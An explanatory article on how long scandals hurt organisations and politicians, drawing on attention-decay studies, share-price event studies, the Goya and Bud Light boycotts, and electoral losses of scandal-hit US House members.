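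A forecaster therefore needs to estimate when the general conversation will end and who will still look the matter up afterwards. For most of these events, a week or two is a good first guess for how long the conversation will last. Job applicants, lenders and business partners may be few, but they tend to check an organisation's past just when they are making a decision about it.

The exact formula matters less, because Igarashi and colleagues tried three other curves that fall quickly and then slowly, and all fitted nearly as well. One of them, a power law plus a constant, did slightly better for deaths and mass murders. Some views during the slow phase may also be unrelated to the event. People read a famous actor's article in any week, and the researchers suspect these routine views explain why the curve after deaths is almost flat.

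One of those three rivals has two exponentials, and it comes from work on much longer periods. It fits citations of scientific papers and patents, and the attention that old songs, films and athletes still receive online. The idea is that conversation fades quickly, but while it lasts people write things down, and the written record fades slowly. If conversation starts at size N, dies out at rate p and turns into records at rate r, and if records fade at rate q, the remaining attention is:

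S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + re^(−qt)]

The larger r is, the more attention remains in the slow phase. This implies that people will look up a controversy that ends in a court judgment or a documentary for longer than an equally prominent one that leaves only posts, although the data behind the model did not include scandals. The conversational phase lasted about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes' biographies, so a forecaster can use the shape of the curve from another field but can't assume the same timescale.

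### A quickening pace

The fast phase has been getting faster. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the world's 50 most used hashtags, hour by hour, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The average peak height did not change, but hashtags reached their peak and fell from it sooner. The paper found a similar acceleration in books, cinema tickets, Google searches and Reddit comments.

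"Accelerating dynamics of collective attention" explains the faster turnover of topics with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. A topic grows because people imitate each other, slows as they tire of it, and then gives way to newer topics. When people produce and consume posts faster, they tire of each topic sooner. Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations showed almost no acceleration, possibly because people use them to find information rather than to follow what is popular. Old scandals may therefore be a poor guide to how long people will talk about a new one, but a better guide to how long they will look it up. The online data end between 2015 and 2018, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

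A bigger story may do little to draw attention away from a company in trouble. In the BBC data, comments on other articles faded only slightly faster when a hit article appeared.

### Accusations a year later

Few studies follow attention to scandals for as long as a year. Silver and Ochsner (2024), in *Changes in Online Moral Discourse About Public Figures During #MeToo*, counted tweets that named 50 men who faced allegations of sexual assault in 2017 and 2018. In three-week periods, they counted 83,532 tweets six months before the allegations, 1,245,772 just after them and 83,376 a year later.

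The near-perfect return to the old level is largely a coincidence, because two men account for almost half of the last figure. Individually, 34 men drew fewer tweets than before the allegations and 16 drew more. Tweets about Harvey Weinstein, the film producer whose case started the wave, rose from 423 to 265,282 and then fell to 7,850, nearly 19 times the original level. The sample also excludes 178 men who drew fewer than 1,500 tweets on the first day, so it covers only the most discussed cases.

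When public attention to a person falls below its level before the controversy, the drop may reflect damage rather than recovery. Tweets about Al Franken fell from 10,841 before the allegations to 3,400 a year after them. He had resigned from the Senate in the meantime, and people have less reason to discuss a former senator, so the lost attention was probably part of the damage.

Silver and Ochsner also measured how often the tweets used words about harm and vice. The frequency rose about fivefold after the allegations, and more for more serious allegations. How well known and well liked the man had been beforehand predicted how far the negative language persisted a year later, but the severity of the allegation did not.

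### Stories that come back

Average curves don't show that some stories peak late. Thirteen of the 98 media storms peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those concerned events people could anticipate, such as trials, elections and votes in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story broke, on the day of the verdict. Litterer and colleagues linked only articles published less than eight days apart, so a story that returns after a longer gap counts as a new storm. Chauvin's sentencing, for example, is counted separately from his trial.

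A second wave of attention can be larger than the first. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) finds far more Google searches for the financier Jeffrey Epstein at his death in jail in August 2019 than at his arrest a month earlier. Anniversaries have a milder effect. Igarashi and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia views rose again after about 365 days, and ended their data at day 300 to keep that rise out of the fitted curves.

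A new case can also revive an old subject. After George Floyd's death in 2020, the political scientist Amber Boydstun began asking why only some events cause media storms, according to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*. The *New York Times* published just over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before 2014, then 705 in 2014, after an officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Coverage returned to its old level within a few years, then rose to 1,525 articles in 2020. More than 1,000 people a year died in encounters with the police throughout, so the problem had not gone away in the quiet years. An organisation that outlasts the headlines without changing the practice behind them can face renewed coverage in the same way.

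Total and average engagement don't distinguish steady attention from a single burst. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (Rushing, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence with a geometric mean, adding 1 to each value so that empty periods don't reduce the result to zero. Engagement of 20, 18, 16, 15 and 14 over five periods has the same average as engagement of 83 followed by four zeros, but the persistence scores are 16.5 and 1.4. The paper scores returns of attention separately, and counts one only if activity resumes after a set period of dormancy.

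They applied these measures to YouTube videos on 37 topics, 19 of them debunked claims, and found that the false stories had no distinctive pattern. An organisation that sees an old accusation resurface therefore can't tell from the timing alone whether somebody is running a campaign against it.

### What remains when people stop looking

A falling search curve shows that fewer people are looking something up, but not what they concluded or what they did about it. It also doesn't show how many people are still searching, because Google Trends sets the busiest month of the chosen period at 100 and scales the others to it (*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US*, 2026). A later, larger peak therefore makes an earlier one look smaller.

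Some damage, like Wirecard's missing money, doesn't depend on attention, and some takes only a short burst of attention to cause. Suppose some people who hear about a scandal cancel a subscription. With attention halving every 1.65 days, 90% of the cancellations would come within five and a half days, but the subscribers would still be gone a year later. A funder who withdraws a grant also does damage that outlasts the attention.

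Brief attention can also bring out further accusations. The *Boston Globe* published its investigation of sexual abuse by Catholic priests in 2002. Of the survivors who came forward about abuse over the preceding four decades, 32% did so that year.

Public attention can fade much faster than a company's reputation recovers. If interest in the video of David Dao followed the Wikipedia pattern, it was below 1% of its peak after a month. In polling, travellers' willingness to consider United was at its lowest at that point, and the loss then halved every nine or ten weeks.

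Post counts are also an imperfect measure of lost business because they miss customers who leave without complaining. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (2026) notes that people in a firestorm mainly complain in public rather than quietly boycott the firm, though those who judge it harshly may do both. In *Developing a social media firestorm scale*, Nuortimo, Harkonen and colleagues propose grading firestorms by reach, intensity of negative feeling and duration of peak activity, much as meteorologists grade hurricanes. All three criteria describe the outrage, so researchers still have to establish how well they predict the damage.

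Hansen and colleagues provide some evidence on how quickly attention fades. For 60 of their brands, they used daily YouGov scores from the previous year to predict how each brand would have scored without the firestorm. In the following week, 58% of the brands scored below the prediction, and two years later 40% did. By then few people remembered what had happened. Of 997 people who each saw a brand's logo, 24% recalled a firestorm about it and 10% gave the right reason.

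The damage seems to have lasted longer than people's memory of the firestorms, but chance could explain much of this pattern. If any shortfall counts as a fall, about half the brands would show one even if firestorms had no effect, and a trend based on one year becomes less reliable when extended over the next two. Chance is less likely to explain why brands that attracted more tweets tended to suffer larger falls, both in the first week and two years later.

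## Share prices, reputation rankings and sales after corporate scandals

Tweets and brand scores show only what people say about a company. To measure what the company loses, researchers have used share prices, ratings by other executives and shoppers' receipts. Share prices have the longest record. They also reflect forecasts, because investors pay for the profits they expect a company to earn over many years. The price on the evening a scandal breaks therefore includes investors' first forecast of the damage.

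### How an event study works

An event study separates that forecast from everything else that moved the price. The basic formula is:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

A return is the percentage change in the value of a share. The expected return is an estimate of what the share would have done without the news, and researchers usually base it on how the share moved with the market beforehand. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, wrote the formula this way:

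AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return on the day and Rm is the whole market's return. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move. They estimated α and β from the 260 trading days ending two days before the announcement.

Suppose α is 0.01%, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1% on the day of the news. The expected return is 0.01% − 1.2%, or −1.19%. If the share falls by 5%, its abnormal return is −3.81%. Adding up the abnormal returns for several days gives a cumulative abnormal return. Averaging this figure over many companies removes much of the effect of unrelated news.

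A short-lived loss of sales should barely move a share price. The company in the first section's table loses 20% of its sales, made up of a lasting 2% and a temporary 18% that halves every two weeks. The temporary part costs it about half a week's sales in total, or 1% of a year's. If profits fall in proportion to sales and the shares cost 15 times yearly profit, the temporary part should lower the share price by less than 0.1% and the lasting part by 2%. A large fall in the share price therefore means that investors expect lasting damage, heavy legal costs or a riskier future.

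If investors tend to overestimate the damage from scandals, shares should fall on the news and then outperform those of similar companies. A single recovery is weak evidence of overreaction, because the company may have had good luck later. Over many cases, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, so a recovery on average would suggest that investors overreacted.

### Eighty scandals involving chief executives

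*The market response to corporate scandals involving CEOs*, a University of Sussex study by Jory, Ngo and colleagues, examined 80 American scandals between 1993 and 2011 that involved a company's chief executive, including fraud, bribery, price fixing, harassment, affairs and false CVs. According to Hakner, share prices fell by between 6.5% and 9.5% in the month after the news, costing shareholders an average of $1.9 billion per company. Personal scandals did as much damage as financial ones. The shares appear to have recovered, since three years later their performance matched that of companies without scandals.

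"Matched" could mean that a company's shares have risen as much as a rival's since the scandal, or that they have also caught up after the initial fall. Suppose a scandal cuts one company's share price from 100 to 92 while a rival's stays at 100, and both then rise 30% over three years, to 119.6 and 130. The two shares have performed equally since the scandal, but the first company's shareholders are still 8% behind. The first share would have to rise 41% to catch up, and only then would the initial fall have been an overreaction.

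The paper's abstract compares the companies "in the long run post-announcement", which fits the first meaning. Jory's 2015 article in The Conversation, *Why scandals aren’t bad for business in the long term*, supports the second. He wrote that reforms after a scandal reassure investors and ensure that share prices rebound to the levels of their rivals.

Even a full recovery would be hard to detect with 80 companies. If a typical share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, the total over three years has a standard deviation of about 55%. Averaging over 80 companies reduces this to about 6%, which is almost as large as the initial fall. A study of this size could easily miss a lasting loss of 8%, or find one where none existed.

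The companies' operating performance is some further evidence that investors were too pessimistic. In later years, their return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a company owns, was up to 10% better than their rivals'. Jory thinks new safeguards, such as independent board members and limits on executives' severance pay, may explain this. If so, some of the investors' forecasts went wrong because companies responded to the scandals. But return on assets also rises when a company sells or writes off assets. A company that earns $8 million on assets of $100 million has a return of 8%. If it gets rid of a tenth of its assets and still earns $8 million, its return rises to 8.9%.

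The sample may also favour recovery. A board can dismiss a chief executive who lied about his degree, and the business he ran is otherwise unchanged. Jory himself writes that unethical people are replaceable. Hakner also describes the better operating results as those of companies that survived their scandals, so companies that failed don't lower the average.

### False accounts and polluted rivers

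Investors react much more strongly to false accounts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that American federal authorities brought against companies from 1978 to 2002. The cases took more than four years on average and produced several pieces of bad news, so the researchers measured the abnormal return on each day that news came out.

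| Type of news | Announcements with price data | Average abnormal return that day |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble, such as corrected accounts or an auditor's departure | 328 | −25.2% |
| Company discloses an official investigation | 230 | −14.4% |
| Authorities bring or settle charges | 586 | −6.6% |
| Investors sue or settle | 272 | −7.0% |

For the 384 companies with sufficient data, these returns added up to an average loss of 38%. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the loss to the correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8% to expected legal penalties. They called the other two-thirds lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms in future.

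For each dollar that false accounts had added to a company's value, shareholders lost that dollar and another $3.08. Of that $3.08, 36 cents came from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. The reputational loss was larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that depend on trust because courts can't enforce them.

Lost reputation is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes the effect of anything else investors learned. For example, managers sometimes falsify accounts because the business is already failing, and news of the fraud then also reveals the failure. The researchers tried to limit this problem by counting only days when news of the case came out.

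The researchers did not test whether share prices recovered between announcements or afterwards. The best sign that the damage lasted is that 34% of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the study period. Of the 384 companies, 194 survived the proceedings as independent businesses, and even these lost 34% on average. Some of the bankrupt companies might have failed without any scandal, but their shareholders did not benefit from a later recovery.

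A forecaster can't apply these figures directly to a company that has just announced an accounting problem. The researchers started with cases that ended in federal action and traced them back to the first bad news, so they left out every company whose bad news didn't lead to federal action. Over the same years, 1,455 companies corrected their published accounts, so at most about 40% of them could have ended up among the 585. This selection also explains why the later news in the table was bad on average, so that pattern doesn't show that investors had been too optimistic on the first day.

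Studies with wider samples seem to find smaller losses. Armour and colleagues mention that Haslem, Hutton and Smith studied a large number of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had, perhaps because their sample included less serious cases.

In pollution cases, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties. According to a digest of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% on the first report of an allegation. Investors seem to have expected these companies to pay their fines and clean-up costs but to lose little business.

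Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and again found no significant reputational loss. In newer cases, they found that share prices fell less and the reputational loss was still insignificant.

### Who was harmed

One explanation for the contrast is that false accounts deceive a company's customers and investors, whom economists call second parties, while pollution mostly harms third parties, who have no dealings with the company. A bank's customers have more reason to leave if it has sold them a bad product than if it has failed to report its trades in other companies' shares to the regulator.

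Armour and colleagues tested this explanation on penalties imposed by Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange from 2001 to early 2011. These cases suit an event study unusually well. The regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. Shareholder lawsuits were also practically unknown in Britain, so investors did not have to guess the cost of a later settlement.

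The researchers began with 341 cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed 28 in which the news had already come out, seven in which the regulator had not specified the compensation, three in which the company had changed owners and five in which other important news came out at the same time, leaving 40. One was a £1 million fine for a Lloyds subsidiary that had mis-sold mortgage endowment policies, with £140 million in compensation for customers. Another was a £750,000 fine for the Royal Bank of Scotland for breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

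| Average, as a share of the company's market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | −0.31% | −0.19% |
| Remainder, or reputational loss | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The fines do not explain the difference, because on average they were larger in the third-party cases. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41% of market value, about nine times the average fine and five times the fine and compensation combined.

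Investors might also have marked down the first group's shares because those companies would have to give up a profitable practice. To check this, the researchers compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational losses did not differ significantly between the two.

But with only 14 third-party cases, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a moderate fall is still possible. The gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 points to 1.5, though it remained significant, when the researchers allowed for company size, industry, the size of the penalty and the 2007 financial crisis. It also shrank when they put back most of the cases they had removed.

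The fall in share prices after harm to customers or investors had not reversed ten days later. It was therefore not a panic that lasted only a day or two, but prices could still have recovered over the following year.

The distinction between second and third parties helps to explain why only some misconduct costs a company more than its penalty, but it can't explain the size of the loss. In Britain, the average reputational loss in the second-party cases was 2.3% of a company's value, whereas false accounts in America cost companies roughly a quarter of theirs. Many of the American companies were small, and all faced accusations about the records that investors use to value a business. Most of the British firms were large banks and insurers that had broken a rule in one part of their operations.

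The British cases mostly concerned a product or practice that had affected many customers. David Dao was a United customer, so a simple reading of the rule would have implied lasting damage to the airline, but other passengers could infer much less about their own next flight from one passenger's injury. A forecaster should therefore ask both whether the victim was a customer and whether the news gives customers in general a reason to expect worse treatment.

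### Admired companies and guilty verdicts

Executives and analysts also seem to pay little attention to most scandals. *Shame on who?* (Nardella, Brammer and Surdu, 2020) is the study behind the Warwick article on *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies. For the ranking, executives, directors and financial analysts rate companies against their competitors from 0 to 10 on nine qualities, such as management and financial soundness. The researchers used each company's average score from 2005 to 2012, and identified from media coverage 3,844 events between 2004 and 2011 in which the ranked companies had reportedly behaved irresponsibly.

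Their final sample contained 1,518 company-years, each covering one company in one year. They tested whether events in one year predicted a change in the company's rating the next year, after allowing for size, profits, debt and several other differences. Having at least one event did not lower ratings on average, and the estimated effect was slightly positive in most groups of companies.

The null result for the average event is weak evidence about the rare scandals that make the front pages. The researchers found more than one event for every yearly rating in their original data, so many events must have been routine for a large company, such as a product recall or a patent dispute.

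The researchers therefore looked at three features of the events, including whether a court had found the company guilty. Each guilty verdict went with a fall of 0.123 points, but this was only weakly significant. Among the quarter of companies with the best records on workers, human rights, communities and products, the fall was 0.318 points and clearly significant. Nardella and colleagues think raters gave these companies the benefit of the doubt until a court confirmed the accusation, then saw them as hypocrites.

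Harm to vulnerable people, such as children or the disabled, made no significant difference overall, but among the companies with the worst social records it was associated with a fall of 0.645 points, the largest in the study. The researchers had predicted that companies with good records would suffer more. Because they tested several features in four groups of companies, the results for single groups need confirmation from new data. The result for guilty verdicts deserves somewhat more trust because they had predicted it.

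The last feature was the amount of anger and sadness in the press coverage, which the researchers measured by multiplying the share of angry and sad words by the total length of the coverage. Companies with more emotional coverage had slightly better ratings a year later. The researchers suggest that heavy coverage pushes companies to repair the damage, or that some raters think the press has been unfair. The measure may also reflect fame, since the press writes more about well-known companies. The volume of outrage did not predict a loss of standing among these raters, which is a reason for caution in using it to judge lasting damage.

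The method could have missed damage in several ways. Executives and analysts may care more about profits than customers or employees do. The survey is annual, so a rating could fall and recover between two surveys. The researchers suggest checking whether events just before a survey have a larger effect than earlier ones. A company also had to appear in consecutive surveys, so one that collapsed after a scandal, as Wirecard did, would have dropped out of the data when its reputation was worst.

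A fall of a third of a point on a ten-point scale is small, even for the most exposed companies, but it suggests that a court's finding matters in a way that an accusation does not. There is usually no verdict on the first day of a scandal, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely one is.

### A boycott that raised sales

Sales figures show directly whether customers carry out their threats to leave. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy Goya products.

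*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) measured how Goya's sales changed after the remarks. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that the study used the shopping records of 33,486 households and allowed for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic's effect on grocery sales. Goya's sales rose by 22% over the two weeks after the remarks, but the increase had disappeared by the end of the third week.

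News coverage had suggested a disaster. More than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott. Unanue exaggerated in the other direction, claiming sales were up 1,000%.

Part of the explanation is that only the 7% of American households that regularly bought Goya products could boycott it, while anyone could join the buycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) cites a survey by the consultancy PwC, which found that about one person in five will boycott a brand over its stance on a cultural issue. If one in five of Goya's regular households had stopped buying, Goya would have lost 1.4% of all American households, and an equal number of new households buying as much would have made up for the loss. Counting angry tweets from customers would miss those new buyers.

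Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but SciTechDaily quotes the researchers as saying that first-time buyers there did not continue to buy the brand. In heavily Democratic counties, a modest boycott effect lasted for up to eight weeks. Latino customers, Goya's most valuable, did not buy less. In the model from the first section, the lasting part of the effect was about zero.

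Anna Tuchman, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in January 2023 that a company in a scandal could feel "a sense of relative calm", because accumulating evidence suggested the effects don't last very long. She also warned that Goya might be a special case and that boycotts of more visible products might have larger or longer effects.

### The beer that did not recover

Three months later, the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted Bud Light in a sponsored Instagram post. Conservatives called for a boycott, and the singer Kid Rock posted a video of himself shooting cases of the beer.

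Many observers expected the Bud Light boycott to pass. In late April, MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) reported a 17% fall in sales but noted in its headline that such boycotts are often short-lived. MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* says most early news coverage played down the chance of a prolonged loss. MASB, an American body that sets standards for measuring marketing, disagreed at the time because its model of brand value pointed to a lasting decline. In June, Hetzner's *Bud Light only has a few months* (2023) reported a warning from a former sales executive at the brewer that the brand had only a few months to prevent a sustained loss of market share.

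The pessimists were right about Bud Light. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that the brand's sales were down 28% in the three months after the controversy. Modelo Especial replaced it as America's best-selling beer. By July 2024, fifteen months after the controversy began, Michelob Ultra had also overtaken Bud Light, leaving it third, according to Fortune (2024).

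Investors also seem to have underestimated the damage at first. Anheuser-Busch InBev, which makes Bud Light, lost 3.1% of its share value in the first month, while the Dow Jones index rose by 2.3%. From these two figures, MASB calculated a shortfall of $7.5 billion relative to the index. This is a crude event study that uses the index's return as the expected return and finds an abnormal return of −5.4%. When ABC News reported the sales figures for mid-May, the shares had fallen by about 11% since the post.

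The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison. Shares in Molson Coors, a rival brewer, rose by 17% in that first month. Anheuser-Busch InBev's shortfall was 20 points against Molson Coors, rather than 5.4 against the index, because the rival gained from the same scandal.

The company lost less than the brand did. Anheuser-Busch InBev also makes Michelob Ultra, so some customers who left Bud Light may have stayed with the brewer. The company reported record worldwide revenue for 2023. According to a CNN report quoted by Townhall (2024), its North American revenue fell by $1.4 billion on the measure that best reflects operating performance, mainly because of Bud Light. That figure is close to an upper limit for the boycott's cost in the region that year, since it also includes losses from other causes.

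### How easily customers could switch

Bud Light and Goya both offended their own customers. Goya's chief executive praised a Republican president, although before the controversy the brand had the most Democratic customers of 300 leading grocery brands, judging by where they lived. Axios partly blamed Bud Light's losses on a mismatch between the brand and its main customers, but the same mismatch did Goya little harm.

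| | Goya, 2020 | Bud Light, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | No equivalent for some products, such as its adobo seasoning | Many similar beers at similar prices |
| Reaction of the other side | Trump supporters bought more | Liberals criticised the brand for not defending Mulvaney |
| Visibility of the product | Low, since few people know which beans a family buys | High in bars and at parties |
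| Effect on sales | Up 22% for two weeks, then back to normal | Down 28% over three months, and still behind two rivals after fifteen |

The clearest difference between the Bud Light and Goya boycotts was how easily customers could switch. Anson Frericks, a former Anheuser-Busch executive, told ABC News that drinkers can choose from thousands of other beers at similar prices, and that almost every shop and bar stocks some of them. In the week to 13 May 2023, Coors Light sales were almost 23% higher than a year earlier, and Miller Lite sales were 21% higher. A cook used to Goya's adobo had no such replacement. Liaukonytė and colleagues treat brand loyalty and switching costs only as possible explanations for the weak Goya boycott, because their data did not include shoppers' reasons.

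The United case fits the same pattern, since many angry travellers had few other airlines to choose from.

However, easy switching should also make it easy to come back, so it explains why Bud Light lost so many customers quickly better than why they stayed away. A drinker who finds that Coors Light tastes much the same has no particular reason to return, even once his anger has passed, whereas someone who gives up a favourite seasoning misses it every time he cooks.

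Shops may then have made the loss harder to reverse. According to county figures in the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, Bud Light's sales fell more in Republican counties at first, but the decline in Democratic counties grew over time. The researchers think shops and distributors had given the beer less shelf space, so people who had never joined the boycott also bought less of it.

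A calculation shows how such a loop can enlarge a loss. Suppose a boycott cuts sales by 20%, shops reduce shelf space in line with sales, and every 10% cut in space reduces sales by a further 3%. The total fall, F, is then 20 + 0.3F, which gives about 29%. If shops restored the space as soon as customers returned, the loss would disappear. The loss lasts if shops have given the space to another beer that sells well enough to keep it.

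The long controversy may have helped turn a temporary change into a habit. According to the brewing trade magazine Brauwelt, the researchers believe that extensive coverage and the company's drawn-out response kept the issue in drinkers' minds. The brewer put the managers responsible on leave, and its chief executive made an ambiguous apology. Political groups also worked to keep the boycott going. Fortune reports that a fund linked to the conservative activist Leonard Leo gave $350,000 to Consumers' Research, which played a central role in the campaign.

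Rice Business describes the Mulvaney post as a mere trigger and argues that Bud Light's decline was years in the making, caused mainly by a mediocre product, low customer satisfaction and poor management. If sales were already falling, comparing them with the year before would overstate the damage from the boycott. But a mediocre product doesn't explain why sales dropped so suddenly in April 2023, or why they dropped more in Republican counties. The older problems may help explain why so few drinkers came back.

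Comparing two brands can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Bud Light had easier substitutes, but it also had critics on both sides, a more visible product and a longer campaign against it. Ease of switching is still useful to a forecaster because anyone can assess it on the first day by asking what an angry customer would buy instead and whether they would miss anything. Most observers in April 2023 relied instead on the record of political boycotts in general. Lasting damage was rare in that record, but few of the products involved were as easy to replace as a light beer.

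## Votes and polls after political scandals

Drinkers who were angry with Bud Light could buy another light beer, but a voter disgusted with a politician usually has one realistic alternative at a general election, the other party's candidate, and may find that much harder to accept. If ease of switching matters in politics too, scandals should do more damage in primaries, where American voters choose their party's candidate before the general election. Elections to the House of Representatives are a good way to check this because all 435 seats come up every two years, and researchers can use official vote counts instead of what people tell pollsters.

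### How many survive

The political scientist Scott Basinger counted 142 scandals involving U.S. representatives and 31 involving senators between 1990 and 2010. More than half concerned corruption or money, and just under a fifth concerned sex. For members who ran again, he measured how their margin of victory (their share of the vote minus the challenger's) had changed since the election before the scandal.

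| | Average change in margin, in points | Sought and won another term |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives with a scandal | −4.3 | 67% |
| Representatives without one | +1.7 | 88% |
| Senators with a scandal | −8.6 | 42% |
| Senators without one | +1.9 | 70% |

Representatives involved in scandals lost about 6 points of margin compared with their colleagues, and senators lost about 10.5. A first-day prediction that the politician would be out of office after the next election would have been right for about a third of the representatives and more than half of the senators. But 30% of senators without a scandal also failed to win another term, so scandals seem to explain only about half of the departures among senators who had one.

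The change in margin varied widely among scandal-hit representatives, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and 37% of them did no worse than at the previous election.

The same loss of support can look larger when a study reports margins instead of vote shares. Steve LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, beat his opponent by 72% to 24% in 2002. The next year, news came out that he had had an affair with his chief of staff. He won in 2004 by 63% to 37%. His vote share fell by 9 points and his margin by 22.

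When a vote moves from one candidate to the other in a two-candidate race, the margin changes by twice as much as the vote share. Basinger's 6 points of margin therefore equal about 3 points of vote share. *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?* (Pereira and Waterbury, 2019) reports that his longer series, which starts in 1972, shows a larger average loss of 5 points of vote share. Over that period, 81% of the representatives with a scandal who ran again won, but only 59% of all those with a scandal returned to the House, so about a quarter must have left before the vote.

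### Who removes the others

Scandal-hit members lose general elections less often than one might expect. In Basinger's data, they were more than twice as likely to resign, retire or lose a primary as to lose the general election.

In *Primary Elections and Political Accountability*, Hirano and Snyder (2012) studied House incumbents who ran again between 1978 and 2008. They counted only relatively serious scandals, such as those the House ethics committee or the Department of Justice investigated. A scandal reduced an incumbent's vote share by about 16 percentage points in the primary and about 10 in the general election.

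Primaries mattered most in districts that were safe for the incumbent's party. In those districts, 18% of incumbents with a scandal lost their primary, compared with fewer than 1% of those without one. Of the scandal-hit incumbents who won their primary there, only about 6% then lost to the other party. This is what ease of switching would predict, because primary voters can reject an incumbent without voting against their party. In competitive districts, scandals did not significantly reduce an incumbent's chance of winning the primary, perhaps because parties there are reluctant to give up a proven winner.

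Another reason for party leaders to act is that one member's scandal can hurt the rest of the party. Brian Hamel, a political scientist who has studied corruption in Italy, told Grossmann (2023), in *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates*, that party leaders there are much more willing than voters to punish an accused politician. Similar fears can end a candidacy without any scandal, as happened to Joe Biden after his 2024 debate with Donald Trump.

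Members who stay can also lose standing with their colleagues, which a forecast based only on votes would miss. *The Legislative Consequences of Congressional Scandals* (2020) reports that scandal-hit members became less effective as legislators and less likely to win prestigious committee seats, sometimes beyond the following term.

### How long voters hold it against them

Two House members had scandals before the 2006 election. John Sweeney, a New York Republican, faced reports of domestic assault and a financial scandal over a ski trip less than a month before the election, and lost. Patrick Kennedy, a Democrat, crashed his car outside the Capitol six months before the election, admitted he was addicted to prescription drugs, and won. Pereira and Waterbury ask whether Kennedy survived because voters had more time to forget. But the scandals also differed in kind, and voters may have more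 sympathy for an addict who seeks treatment than for a man accused of assault.

To separate timing from such differences, Pereira and Waterbury took a list of 246 House scandals from 1972 to 2010 and dated each by when the news broke. Among members who remained in office, scandals significantly reduced the incumbent's vote only if they broke within twelve months of the election, except for sex scandals, which hurt incumbents whenever they broke during the two-year term.

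The researchers explain both results by availability, or what voters can easily call to mind. They used Google Trends data to compare members from the same state who had different kinds of scandal in the same term, and found that sex scandals attracted more attention online than any other kind. On this account, sex scandals last because people keep hearing about them, though voters may also care more about them.

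*The lingering effect of scandals in congressional elections* (Praino, Stockemer and Moscardelli, 2013) found longer-lasting damage. According to Pacific Standard's *That Lingering Whiff of Scandal Lasts About 4 Years*, incumbents' margins fell by an average of 12 points at the first election, were still 5 points down at the second, and returned to their old level at the third, in the fourth year.

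| | Pereira and Waterbury | Praino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 246 House scandals, 1972–2010 | 88 members referred to the ethics committee, 1972–2006 |
| Outcome | Share of the vote | Margin of victory |
| Comparison | Scandals that broke early or late in a term | Successive elections after a scandal |
| Time until the effect faded | About a year, except for sex scandals | About four years |

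The two studies' estimates of the initial loss are closer than they look, because 12 points of margin are about 6 points of vote share, and the loss in Basinger's longer series is 5 points. A loss of that size is easier to survive than it sounds, because the average House race in the period had a margin of about 33 points.

The studies disagree about how long the effect lasts. If it eventually fades to zero, a fall from 12 points to 5 in two years implies a half-life of about 19 months. A scandal that broke eighteen months before an election should then still have about half the effect of a fresh one, but Pereira and Waterbury found no reliable effect. Half of a 5-point loss is 2.5 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with only a fraction of their cases, so low statistical power may explain some of the disagreement.

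The cases also differ in severity. Praino and colleagues chose ethics referrals because these accusations were public and reasonably well founded. A referral can lead to hearings, a report and a formal punishment, each of which gives voters a new reason to think about the scandal. Many of the 246 scandals on the longer list probably led to none of these.

### Members who leave before the vote

Another possible explanation is that the worst cases drop out of the data. A member whose scandal breaks early in the term has time to resign, retire or lose a primary, but one whose scandal breaks in October is still on the ballot in November. Early scandals could therefore look milder even if voters never forgot them.

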